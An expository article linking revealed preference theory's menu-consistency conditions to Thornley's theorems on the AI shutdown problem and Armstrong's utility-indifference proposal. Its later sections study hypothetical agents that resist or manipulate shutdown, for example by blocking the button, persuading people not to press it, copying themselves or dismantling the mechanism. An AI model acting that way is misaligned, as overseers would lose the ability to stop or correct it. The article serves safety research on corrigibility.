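# Consistency of choice across option sets, revealed preference and the AI shutdown theorems

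## Menus, choice functions and the consistency conditions

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people prefer from what they choose. If someone takes tea when coffee is also available, economists infer that this person likes tea at least as much as coffee. One choice does not establish a stable preference, because the same person might take coffee once cocoa is also offered. Economists therefore assume that choices from different menus satisfy consistency conditions. A menu is the set of options available in one choice, and a consistency condition is a rule about how choices from one menu must relate to choices from another.

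Such conditions also matter for the shutdown problem in AI safety. The problem is to design an AI agent that pursues its goals competently but still shuts down when its operators press a shutdown button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. This is hard because an agent that prefers the outcomes in which it keeps running has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems about when agents will resist shutdown assume that an agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is on the menu.

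### From shopping baskets to arbitrary menus

Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938 with a consumer who buys a basket of goods at known prices out of a known income. Economists of the time explained purchases by a utility function, a numerical measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe. As Bossert and Suzumura recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009), Samuelson wanted to start again from purchases alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He replaced utility with one postulate, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference: a consumer who selects basket one over basket two "does not at the same time select two over one".

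Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and three loaves. The shopper could have afforded six apples and one loaf, which would have cost $8. The next week apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1. The shopper now buys six apples and one loaf for $13, although last week's basket would have cost only $11. The shopper has chosen each basket over the other, so no fixed strict ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

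Samuelson derived almost all the known restrictions on consumer demand from this postulate, but it did not exclude longer cycles, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap by extending the axiom to chains of any length. A consumer who obeys the extended axiom behaves exactly like one who maximizes a utility function, so the extension brought back the concept of utility that Samuelson had set out to remove. Later work showed that a consumer who obeys only the weak axiom can fall into a longer cycle when there are three or more goods, but not when there are two. The gap also matters for real data. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which uses 50 budget choices per subject, points out that a subject's choices can pass the weak axiom and still contain a longer cycle.

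In 1959, Kenneth Arrow argued that the appeal of the weak axiom comes from thinking about choices between two things, not from anything about prices and incomes. He therefore let the options be anything and the menus include every finite set of them. In 1971, Amartya Sen showed that menus of two and three options are enough for the main results. In this setting the mathematics is elementary, and the theory applies as readily to voters, committees and machines as to shoppers.

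### Choice functions and rankings

A choice function C assigns to each menu S the set C(S) of options that the agent might choose from S. C(S) is a nonempty subset of S and may contain several options. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, describes C(S) as the set of options whose selection an observer cannot rule out. Here, an option in C(S) is called "choosable" from S.

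A choosable set is harder to observe than to define. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines a diner at a cafeteria who has the burrito on Monday, the pasta on Tuesday and the sushi on Wednesday. An observer might treat the days as three draws from one menu and conclude that all three dishes are choosable, or might treat the week as a single choice of a plan, which leaves one observation and almost nothing to infer from it. In a laboratory, the experimenter can ask people to cross out the options they reject, and can then treat the remaining options as C(S).

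A preference relation R compares options in pairs, where x R y means "x is at least as good as y". The relation is complete if, for every pair of options x and y, x R y or y R x or both. It is transitive if x R y and y R z imply x R z. The agent strictly prefers x to y if x R y holds and y R x does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. A complete and transitive relation ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

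Completeness and transitivity can both be doubted. Border writes that a person offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr may have no feeling that relates the two, which is different from being indifferent between them. That person's preferences would be incomplete. Transitivity of indifference is doubtful because someone may be unable to tell n micrograms of sugar in coffee from n + 1, for every n, and still care about the difference between one microgram and ten million.

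An agent chooses by a ranking if C(S) always consists of the options in S that rank at least as high as everything else in S. This is a weak standard, because the ranking itself need not be sensible. Border's example is a person with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1001 and $1001 to $1. This person takes $1001 over $1 and takes $2 when all three sums are available, and both choices fit that ranking.

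### The four conditions

In the formulas below, ∈ means "is a member of", ⊆ means "is contained in", and S ∪ T is the menu that contains every option in S or T.

Contraction consistency, or property α, requires that if S ⊆ T, x ∈ S and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S). An option that is choosable from a menu must stay choosable when other options are removed. The best-known violation is a restaurant story from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Schenone retells in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2024). A diner offered chicken or steak tartare takes the chicken. When frog legs are also available, the diner takes the steak tartare, which was not choosable from the smaller menu. This is sensible, because frog legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can never tell from choices alone whether an agent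 is inconsistent.

Expansion consistency, or property γ, requires that an option choosable from each of two menus also be choosable from the two combined: if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T). Border gives a simple violation. Offered any two of x, y and z, the agent might take either one, but offered all three, it might take x or y and never z. This violates γ because z is choosable from both {x, z} and {y, z}, whose union is {x, y, z}.

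Property β is the condition that if S ⊆ T and both x and y are in C(S), then x ∈ C(T) exactly when y ∈ C(T). So if two options are both choosable from a menu, adding more options must leave either both choosable or neither. Schenone describes a traveller who violates this. The traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but might choose either option when the menu is Brussels and Korea, or Amsterdam and Korea. From all three, the traveller might choose Amsterdam or Korea. This violates β because Brussels and Korea are both choosable when they are the only options, but once Amsterdam is added, Korea is still choosable but Brussels is not.

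The weak axiom, in its general form, says that for any two menus S and T that both contain x and y, if x ∈ C(S) and y ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(T). In other words, if x is choosable from one menu that contains y, then x must be choosable from any menu that contains x and from which y is choosable. The diner violates this axiom. Steak tartare is choosable from the three-dish menu, which also contains chicken, and chicken is choosable from the two-dish menu. Steak tartare should therefore be choosable from the two-dish menu too, but it is not. Border gives four readings of Samuelson's original wording for agents with several choosable options. All four are equivalent if every menu has exactly one choosable option.

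The table gives three full patterns of choice from x, y and z. The pattern in the α column comes from *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022). The β column shows the traveller's choices, where x is Amsterdam, y is Brussels and z is Korea, and the γ column shows Border's example.

| Menu | Violates α | Violates γ | Violates β |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x or y | x |
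| {y, z} | y | y or z | y or z |
| {x, z} | x | x or z | x or z |
| {x, y, z} | x or y | x or y | x or z |
| Other conditions | γ and β hold | α holds, β fails | α and γ hold |
| Weak axiom | fails | fails | fails |

### Names with more than one meaning

Authors use "expansion consistency" for a family of conditions, and Tyson separates three of them. Weak Expansion is γ. Strong Expansion, which Sen called β(+), requires that when a menu grows and at least one of the old options is choosable from the larger menu, everything that was choosable before remains so. Brandt and Dong note that this is stronger than β in general but equivalent to β for any agent who satisfies α. Adjunct Expansion requires that when a menu grows and none of the new options is choosable, everything that was choosable before remains so. Strong Expansion implies both γ and Adjunct Expansion, but neither of those implies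 the other. From here on, "expansion consistency" means only γ.

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is a worse name because it refers to several different conditions. John Nash used it for α in a 1950 theory of bargaining. Arrow used it for a condition on voting, under which the social ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Arrow's condition concerns changes in the ballots, whereas α concerns changes in the menu. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, remark that people, allegedly including Arrow, sometimes confuse the voting condition with a condition on menus. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, also use the name for a set-theoretic form of the weak axiom and for Luce's axiom for agents who choose at random. It is therefore safer to avoid the phrase and name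 the specific condition. The bargaining literature also uses the names Chernoff axiom for α and dual Chernoff axiom for β, as in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025).

### When choices come from a ranking

Two classical results connect these conditions to preference. Both assume that the choice function is defined on every finite menu of the available options.

Arrow and Sen showed that three conditions are then equivalent: the agent satisfies α and β, the agent satisfies the weak axiom, and the agent chooses the best options according to some complete and transitive ranking.

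Together, α and β imply the weak axiom. If menus S and T both contain x and y, with x choosable from S and y choosable from T, then α implies that both options are choosable from the pair {x, y}. Since this pair is a subset of T and y is choosable from T, β implies that x is also choosable from T, as the weak axiom requires.

The weak axiom implies that the relation R is a ranking, where x R y means that x is choosable from {x, y}. R is complete because something is always choosable from a pair. To show that R is transitive, suppose x R y and y R z. At least one option is choosable from {x, y, z}. If z is choosable, then by the weak axiom y is too, because y is choosable from {y, z}. Likewise, if y is choosable, so is x. So x is choosable from {x, y, z} in every case. By the weak axiom, if z is choosable from {x, z}, then x is too. Since at least one of them must be choosable from that pair,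 x R z. A similar comparison of pairs with larger menus shows that C(S) contains exactly the R-best members of S.

Conversely, choosing the best options under a transitive ranking satisfies both α and β. An option that is best in a large menu is also best in any smaller part of that menu that includes the option, which gives α. Two options that are both best in a small menu are tied. By transitivity, tied options are at least as good as exactly the same things, so either both are best in a larger menu or neither is, which gives β.

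The argument uses the menu of three options to rule out cycles, which is why it needs the assumption about menus. Suppose an agent picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. These three choices alone satisfy the weak axiom, since no two of the menus share more than one option. But if the agent also chooses from {x, y, z}, any choice violates the axiom, because the agent rejected that option in one of the pairs. Bossert and Suzumura stress that the equivalence breaks down when the observed menus are an arbitrary collection.

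Economists disagree about how much this result matters. Social scientists never have choices from every finite menu, as Border observes, and shops do not offer customers pairs and triples. Sen answered this objection in 1973 by arguing that anyone who treats the weak axiom as an assumption about the agent, rather than a hypothesis to test, has no good reason to assume it for budgets but not for other menus. *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (He 2012) proves the same equivalence without requiring pairs and triples. It requires only that every option is choosable from some menu in a basic collection, and that the agent also chooses from the menus formed by combining up to three menus in that collection.

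### When choices come from pairwise comparisons only

The other classical result, which Sen published in 1971, does not require β. An agent satisfies α and γ if and only if there is a pairwise preference relation such that, for every menu S, C(S) consists of the options in S to which no other option in S is strictly preferred. The relation need not be transitive.

The proof again derives the relation from choices between pairs of options. By α, an option choosable from S is choosable from every pair it forms with another member of S. Conversely, if x is choosable from each of those pairs, then by γ it is choosable from their union, which is S. So α and γ together mean that choices from pairs determine choices from all other menus. The one remaining restriction on the relation is that its strict preferences cannot form a cycle, because the agent would then have nothing to choose from the menu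 consisting of the cycle's members.

The traveller with the three destinations is an agent of this kind. Amsterdam beats Brussels, and Korea neither beats nor loses to either city. When all three are available, the traveller rejects only Brussels, the only destination that another one beats. If "neither beats nor loses to" meant indifference, transitivity would fail, because Korea would be exactly as good as both cities even though Amsterdam is better than Brussels. If it meant instead that the traveller cannot compare Korea with either city, the strict preferences would be transitive but completeness would fail. Choices from these menus do not distinguish the two readings.

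Even strict preferences can fail to be transitive under α and γ. For example, an agent might strictly prefer x to y and y to z but have no preference between x and z. Only x is then choosable from {x, y, z}, but both x and z are choosable from {x, z}. Tyson shows that adding Adjunct Expansion to α and γ excludes this case and makes strict preference transitive, while still allowing for options that the agent cannot compare.

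### Two different failures behind one violation

An agent who violates the weak axiom does not choose by a complete and transitive ranking. Schenone distinguishes two ways this can happen by splitting the axiom into two conditions, τ and ρ, which together are equivalent to it.

Condition τ concerns only pairs. If the agent takes only x from {x, z}, and z is choosable from {z, y}, then the agent takes only x from {x, y}. Schenone proves that τ holds exactly when the agent's choices from pairs form a complete and transitive ranking. Condition ρ links pairs to larger menus. For any options x and y and any set B of options, x is choosable from B ∪ {x, y} exactly when it is choosable from {x, y} and from B ∪ {x}. Condition ρ holds exactly when the pairwise relation explains the choices from every menu, even if that relation is not transitive. By Sen's result, ρ is equivalent to α and γ together.

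The traveller satisfies ρ and violates τ. The traveller's choices from pairs predict the choice from all three destinations, but they do not form a ranking. Schenone contrasts this with a shopper choosing fruit. In pairs, apples beat everything, bananas and kiwis are on a par, and dates lose to everything, which gives a ranking. Offered all four, the shopper might take apples or dates. The shopper therefore satisfies τ but violates ρ, because the ranking does not determine the choice from the larger menu. The agent whose strict preferences form a cycle violates both conditions.

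An experimenter can therefore test τ with pairs alone, but needs menus of at least three options to test ρ. Pairwise choices that form a consistent ranking are no evidence about whether the agent will still follow that ranking when another option is added to the menu.

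## Where the shutdown theorems assume menu-independence

An AI agent that can interfere with its shutdown button has at least three options: leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Predicting its choice from its preferences between pairs of outcomes requires assuming that those preferences stay the same when all three actions are available. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) states this assumption and uses it in all three of its theorems.

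### The button and the three actions

Thornley models an agent that has already finished training. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions. The agent is usually unsure which trajectory will follow from an action, so each action gives it a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong. The agent only has to act as if it had beliefs and preferences, whether or not it has a mind.

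The basic relation is weak preference, the "at least as good as" relation of the previous section, now applied to lotteries. An agent has a preferential gap between two lotteries if it weakly prefers neither to the other. An agent lacks a preference between two lotteries if it strictly prefers neither, so a lack of preference can be either indifference or a preferential gap. The assumption connecting preferences to behaviour is that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available action.

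The First Theorem is about moments when the agent can affect whether people press the button at the next step. The agent then has three actions. The numbers in the last column are examples.

| Action | What the agent does | Probability of a press | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | tries to stop a press | f, lower than g | 0.1 |
| Leave | leaves the button alone | g | 0.5 |
| Cause | tries to bring about a press | h, higher than g | 0.9 |

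The agent shuts down immediately if people press the button and keeps running otherwise. The three actions change only the probability of a press, so the agent loses nothing by manipulating the button, and its choice doesn't affect what happens after a press or after no press. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse at such a moment if it reliably chooses Prevent, and shutdown-seeking if it reliably chooses Cause.

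### The six conditions of the First Theorem

Menu-independence, which Thornley calls Option Set Independence, is the condition that if an agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y given one menu of options, it weakly prefers X to Y given every menu. The diner who switches from chicken to steak tartare when frog legs are also available would violate this condition, if the diner's choices reflect preferences between the dishes.

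Given this condition, we can say that an agent prefers X to Y without saying what else is on the menu. The other five conditions all rely on this way of speaking:

- Transitivity: the agent's weak preferences between lotteries are transitive.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it now. It has to think only one step ahead.
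- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one, where it gets Y if it does not get X.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it does not mind when probability moves from one to the other inside a larger lottery. For example, it is indifferent between a lottery with a 10% chance of X, 40% of Y and 50% of Z and a lottery with a 30% chance of X, 20% of Y and 50% of Z.
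- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care a great deal about whether people press the button.

By the First Theorem, an agent that satisfies all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably choose Cause if it has the opposite preference.

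### How the proof uses menu-independence

Let U be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery it expects after a press. A trajectory includes the agent's own actions, so strictly U and P each have three versions, which differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. The two indifference conditions therefore make the agent indifferent between the three versions of U, and between the three versions of P.

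Suppose the agent prefers U to P. By Backward Induction, it treats each action as a mixture of U and P. In the example, Prevent gives a 90% chance of U, Leave gives 50% and Cause gives 10%. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a 90% chance of U to a 50% or 10% chance. By Transitivity, this holds across the different versions of U and P, so the agent prefers Prevent to both Leave and Cause. It therefore never chooses Leave or Cause, so it chooses Prevent. If the agent instead prefers P to U, the same reasoning shows that it chooses Cause.

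Thornley relies throughout this argument on menu-independence, which allows preferences about lotteries that are not on the menu to settle preferences between those that are. The argument starts from a preference between U and P, but the agent cannot choose either outright at this moment because its menu contains only the three mixtures. One step of the proof also involves a lottery that no action provides, a 90% chance of U in trajectories where the agent left the button alone.

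Menu-independence also allows comparisons between two actions to settle a choice among three. Without it, an agent might choose Prevent when the only alternative is Leave or Cause, but choose Leave when all three are available. Testing two actions at a time would make this agent look shutdown-averse, although it leaves the button alone when it has all three options.

That pattern violates contraction consistency, because Leave is choosable from the full menu but not from the smaller menu of Prevent and Leave. Contraction consistency would be enough for this last step of the proof. If Leave is not choosable when the only alternative is Prevent, it is not choosable from all three, and the same reasoning rules out Cause. Something must be choosable, so the agent chooses Prevent. The earlier steps need more than contraction consistency, since they concern lotteries that the agent cannot choose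 at that moment.

### Why useful agents have preferences about shutdown

The First Theorem would not be a concern if the agent never had a preference between shutting down and continuing. The Second Theorem shows that this is hard to achieve in a useful agent, one that pursues its goals competently when nobody is telling it to shut down. The theorem assumes menu-independence, Transitivity and Completeness, so the agent has no preferential gaps.

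Suppose an agent satisfies these three conditions and lacks a preference between X and Y. According to the theorem, if the agent prefers some option Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y, and if it prefers X to Z, it also prefers Y to Z. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

Let X ≿ Y mean that the agent weakly prefers X to Y. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent is indifferent between X and Y, which means X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. Let X+ be any lottery that the agent strictly prefers to X. Then X+ ≿ X, and since X ≿ Y, Transitivity gives X+ ≿ Y. If Y ≿ X+ were also true, then X ≿ Y and Transitivity would give X ≿ X+, which is false because the agent strictly prefers X+ to X. So the agent strictly prefers X+ to Y.

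Next, let X− be any lottery that the agent ranks strictly below X. Since Y ≿ X and X ≿ X−, Transitivity gives Y ≿ X−. If X− ≿ Y were also true, then Y ≿ X would give X− ≿ X, which is false. So the agent strictly prefers Y to X−. Swapping X and Y gives the rest of the theorem.

Menu-independence matters because the proof combines comparisons that could come from different menus. Without it, an agent offered only two options at a time could be indifferent between X and Y, prefer X+ to X, and still be indifferent between X+ and Y.

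Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its trajectory is either short, ending in an early shutdown, or long. In either case it discovers between 0 and 5 facts, so there are six short trajectories and six long ones. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. This seems like a reasonable minimum requirement, since otherwise nobody could rely on the agent to find facts.

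There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long trajectory with 2 facts. By the Second Theorem, it prefers every long trajectory with more than 2 facts to that short trajectory, and it prefers the short trajectory to every long one with fewer than 2. For each short trajectory, the agent can therefore lack a preference with respect to at most one long trajectory. So it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and must have a strict preference in at least 30.

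An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this maximum. It is indifferent when the two numbers are equal, and it prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs and the short one in 15 others. Thornley concedes that the example is too precise, because a useful agent only needs to prefer more facts in general. Even so, an agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths. By the First Theorem, these preferences will often give it a reason to manipulate the button.

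### When manipulation is costly or the agent dislikes it

Manipulating the button would usually take time and resources. The Third Theorem concerns an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and menu-independent, and depend only on how well it achieves its goals at each step and on when the button is pressed, if ever. If such an agent will sometimes accept less at an earlier step to get more at a later one, it will in some cases also accept less earlier to prevent or cause a later press. A more patient agent will give up more to do this.

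Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If a press of the shutdown button at the second step would stop it from discovering the 101 facts, the agent will give up the 50 to prevent the press.

To be sure that an agent will not manipulate its button, we must be sure that it violates at least one condition of the theorems. Thornley therefore asks of each condition whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. An agent without Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead. Better Chances seems necessary for sensible action under uncertainty. It is also hard to see how violating Transitivity would keep an agent from manipulating the button.

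Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation looks easier to give up, because developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Its dislike of interfering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity that it meets only after training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges the indifference condition but not menu-independence.

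Thornley proposes giving up Completeness by training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The remaining possibility is to give up menu-independence, as Thornley says Stuart Armstrong's indifference proposal does.

### Armstrong's correcting term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it would have no reason to interfere. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) explains that this changes the agent's values rather than its beliefs, so nobody has to convince a powerful AI of the falsehood that people will never set off the explosives.

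A fixed reward for shutting down does not reliably stop an agent from trying to influence whether people press the shutdown button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed a simple model in which the agent acts, people either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. The utility function U_N scores normal operation, and U_S scores shutdown. The agent will accept some loss to make a press less likely if the reward for shutdown is too low, or more likely if it is too high. Even a well-chosen reward stops working when the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery can now achieve more by continuing to run, so it gains a reason to avoid shutdown.

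The reward therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's technique and added a correcting term to the utility of shutdown. For a first action a, the term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

where E[U_N | no press; a] is the value that the agent expects under U_N if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. After a press, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a). The first part of the term compensates the agent for what it would have achieved by continuing, and the second part takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not people press the button. The term does not depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent still does whatever scores best under U_S, which is to shut down.

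The formula in Armstrong's 2015 paper works in the same way. A shutdown signal travels along a wire, and a chance event either blocks it or lets it through. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility is its original utility, minus the utility it expected in that case, plus the utility it expected if the event blocked the signal. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong 2017) describes such terms as corrective rewards, equal to the difference between two expected values.

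The fact-discovering agent illustrates how preferences then vary with the options. Suppose that pressing the shutdown button would stop the agent after it had discovered 2 facts, and that without a press it could discover only 3 in total. The correcting term raises the value of the short trajectory to 3, so the agent is indifferent between the two trajectories. Now suppose that the agent could also use a better method and discover 5 facts if it kept running. It would use that method, so the correcting term raises the value of the short trajectory to 5. The agent now prefers the short trajectory with 2 facts to the long one with 3, only because a third trajectory has become available.

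The agent escapes the Second Theorem because its indifference depends on the set of options. With one set, it is indifferent between the short trajectory and 3 facts in a long one, and with another, between the same short trajectory and 5 facts in a long one. Yet it always prefers 5 facts to 3 in a long trajectory. These sets include the options the agent would have had if the button had not been pressed.

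### Why indifference does not solve the problem

An agent with this correcting term has no reason to give up even a little utility just to change the probability of a press. But Soares and colleagues found that it can still have reasons to manipulate the button. It acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it evaluates each action by what it expects to happen if nobody does.

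They illustrate the problem with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 units of utility if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The correcting term gives it the same expected utility after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, which causes its own shutdown if the coin lands tails.

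For the same reason, the agent would remove a device that pressed the button after heads. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to behaving destructively after bad luck, so that people would shut it down. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and suggest that reasoning differently about hypothetical events might fix it.

They think another failure is harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and could design the machinery to stop safely when people press the shutdown button. If this takes any extra effort, the agent will not do it. Machinery that keeps running after a press makes shutdown much worse according to U_S, but the correcting term fully compensates the agent for that loss, so the agent will accept any loss under U_S for the smallest gain under U_N.

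Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. Armstrong acknowledges other limits. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the shutdown mechanism and might dismantle it for raw materials. It will also give up anything it may value after its values change in exchange for a tiny gain now. Armstrong regards this trade-off as a necessary feature of indifference.

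Thornley thinks giving up menu-independence is somewhat promising, but cites these failures as objections to Armstrong's version. The theorems imply that an agent that never manipulates its button must violate one of the conditions, but violating one may not be enough to prevent manipulation.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also let preferences about shutdown vary, but make them depend on the person's instruction. They derive results like Thornley's from the assumption that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent of each other. They then drop this assumption and make shutting down better if the person says "shut down", and staying on better if the person says "don't shut down". The instruction takes absolute priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh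 it. This approach is compatible with menu-independence, because the agent's preferences depend on what the person has said and not on what else the agent could do.

### Menu-independent preferences and consistent choices

The theorems assume menu-independent preferences, but we can observe only choices. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) showed that menu-independent preferences imply a corresponding condition on choice, but not the reverse.

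Sen's 1971 result already covers the first direction for agents that follow maximality, meaning they might choose any option that no other available option beats. If such an agent has the same preferences on every menu, its choices satisfy contraction and expansion consistency. So if its choices violate either condition, its preferences must depend on the menu.

An example shows why the reverse fails. Suppose an agent always takes x when x is available, and takes y from the menu {y, z}. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, since they fit the ranking x, then y, then z. But the agent might prefer z to y whenever x is also available. Its preference between y and z would then depend on the menu, and its choices would not show this, because it always takes x from the larger menu.

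Armstrong's proposal is a less artificial case. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent ranks its first actions by the utility it expects from each if nobody presses the button. If later options and probabilities are held fixed, that value does not depend on which other first actions are available, so the agent's choices among first actions always satisfy the weak axiom. But the value it assigns to shutting down still depends on what it could have done if it had kept running.

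## The case that consistency gives revealed preference its content

Suppose an agent picks w from a menu of w, x, y and z. An observer who concludes that the agent prefers w has only restated the choice, unless the conclusion also helps predict what the agent will pick from other menus. Such predictions require a consistency condition that links choices across menus. For example, if the agent always picks exactly one option and satisfies contraction consistency, the observer can predict that it will also pick w from {w, x}, from {w, y, z} and from the four other smaller menus that offer w alongside something else.

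Economists use revealed preference this way in practice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who describe the usual aim as extending what is known about choices from some menus to all the others. Economists fit a utility function to observed choices, then predict that the agent will maximize the same function when choosing from other menus. The function can be useful for this even if it corresponds to nothing in the agent's mind. Because these predictions can be wrong, the theory can also fail, as Samuelson wanted. Bossert and Suzumura recount that he looked for conditions that a finite number of observations could refute.

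### Counting what the conditions exclude

A theory that allowed every pattern of choice would predict nothing, so one way to measure the content of the consistency conditions is to count the patterns they exclude. For agents that pick exactly one option from every menu, contraction consistency alone is equivalent to the weak axiom, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008) note in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. Such an agent satisfies contraction consistency exactly when its choices fit a ranking without ties.

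Three options form three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings, and each ranking determines the choice from every menu, so only 6 of the 24 choice functions fit a ranking. Four options form six menus of two, four menus of three and one menu of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions, of which only 24 fit a ranking.

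| Options | Choice functions | Fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | about 1 in 2.6 billion |

The last column is also the chance that an agent would look consistent if it picked once from each menu at random. A test with three options is therefore weak, because a quarter of random pickers would pass it, whereas almost none would pass a test with four. The shares do not show how many real agents are consistent, since real agents do not choose at random.

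The conditions exclude even more if several options may be choosable from the same menu. Four options then have 26,254,935 choice functions, of which 75 fit a ranking with ties. Contraction and expansion consistency together allow 543, and they do not require the agent's preferences to be complete or transitive. An agent without a complete ranking can therefore still be highly predictable.

Consistency also reduces the number of observations needed. An agent with a strict ranking of four options reveals the whole ranking in three choices: one from the full menu, one from the three options left over, and one from the last two. These three choices determine what it would choose from the other eight menus. Without consistency, the same observations would leave 864 choice functions possible.

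Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved a general result of this kind. It uses a standard from statistical learning theory, under which a learner who sees random examples must, with high probability, find a rule that predicts most new cases correctly. For choice functions that fit a ranking, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of options, while the number of menus grows much faster. Twenty options form more than a million menus. Kalai also proved that, by this standard, no other class of choice functions that treats all the options alike is easier to learn.

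More permissive theories fit more behaviour but predict less. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* makes this point about models that economists built to accommodate choices that expected utility theory rules out. These models are more flexible and so more prone to overfitting, which means matching accidents in the observed choices that will not recur. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows someone's choices from every menu but nothing about their context, and who looks first for a single ranking to explain them. In the extreme case, if the observer could use a separate ranking for each menu, the rankings would explain any choice function and so predict nothing.

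Prediction requires some link between menus, but the link can be weaker than the weak axiom. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first eliminates any resort if another on the menu has more stars and a lower price, and then applies a complicated rule to the rest. Suppose the traveller takes A over B and C over A, but B has more stars than C and costs less. When all three are available, B eliminates C and the traveller takes A. This violates contraction consistency, because the traveller rejects A when only A and C are available.

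The traveller's choices still follow a rule, which Rubinstein and Salant call exclusion consistency. If adding an option to a menu leads the traveller to pick neither that option nor the earlier choice, the traveller never picks the earlier choice from any menu containing the added option. With three options, 12 of the 24 choice functions satisfy this rule: the 6 that fit a ranking and the 6 in which the choices from pairs form a cycle. An observer can therefore still predict the choice from all three options only if the choices from pairs form a ranking.

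### A definition of preference for artificial agents

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preference in terms of choices between two options. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when offered just those two. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose at random.

Thornley uses "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, because behaviour is all that matters for shutdown, but does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour. An agent that disables its shutdown button is equally hard to stop whether it fears being switched off or has no feelings. *Preferences and Positivist Methodology* defends a similar view of economics, on which statements about preferences in models are convenient shorthand for hypotheses about what people will choose in given circumstances.

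Under this definition, developers can make an agent lack a preference between two trajectories just by training it to choose between them at random. The definition also makes preferential gaps observable. Thornley's example is a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. A customer who was indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would always take mint with chips over pistachio. Some other authors assume that an agent without a preference sticks with what it already has, but Thornley points out that some menus have no obvious status quo.

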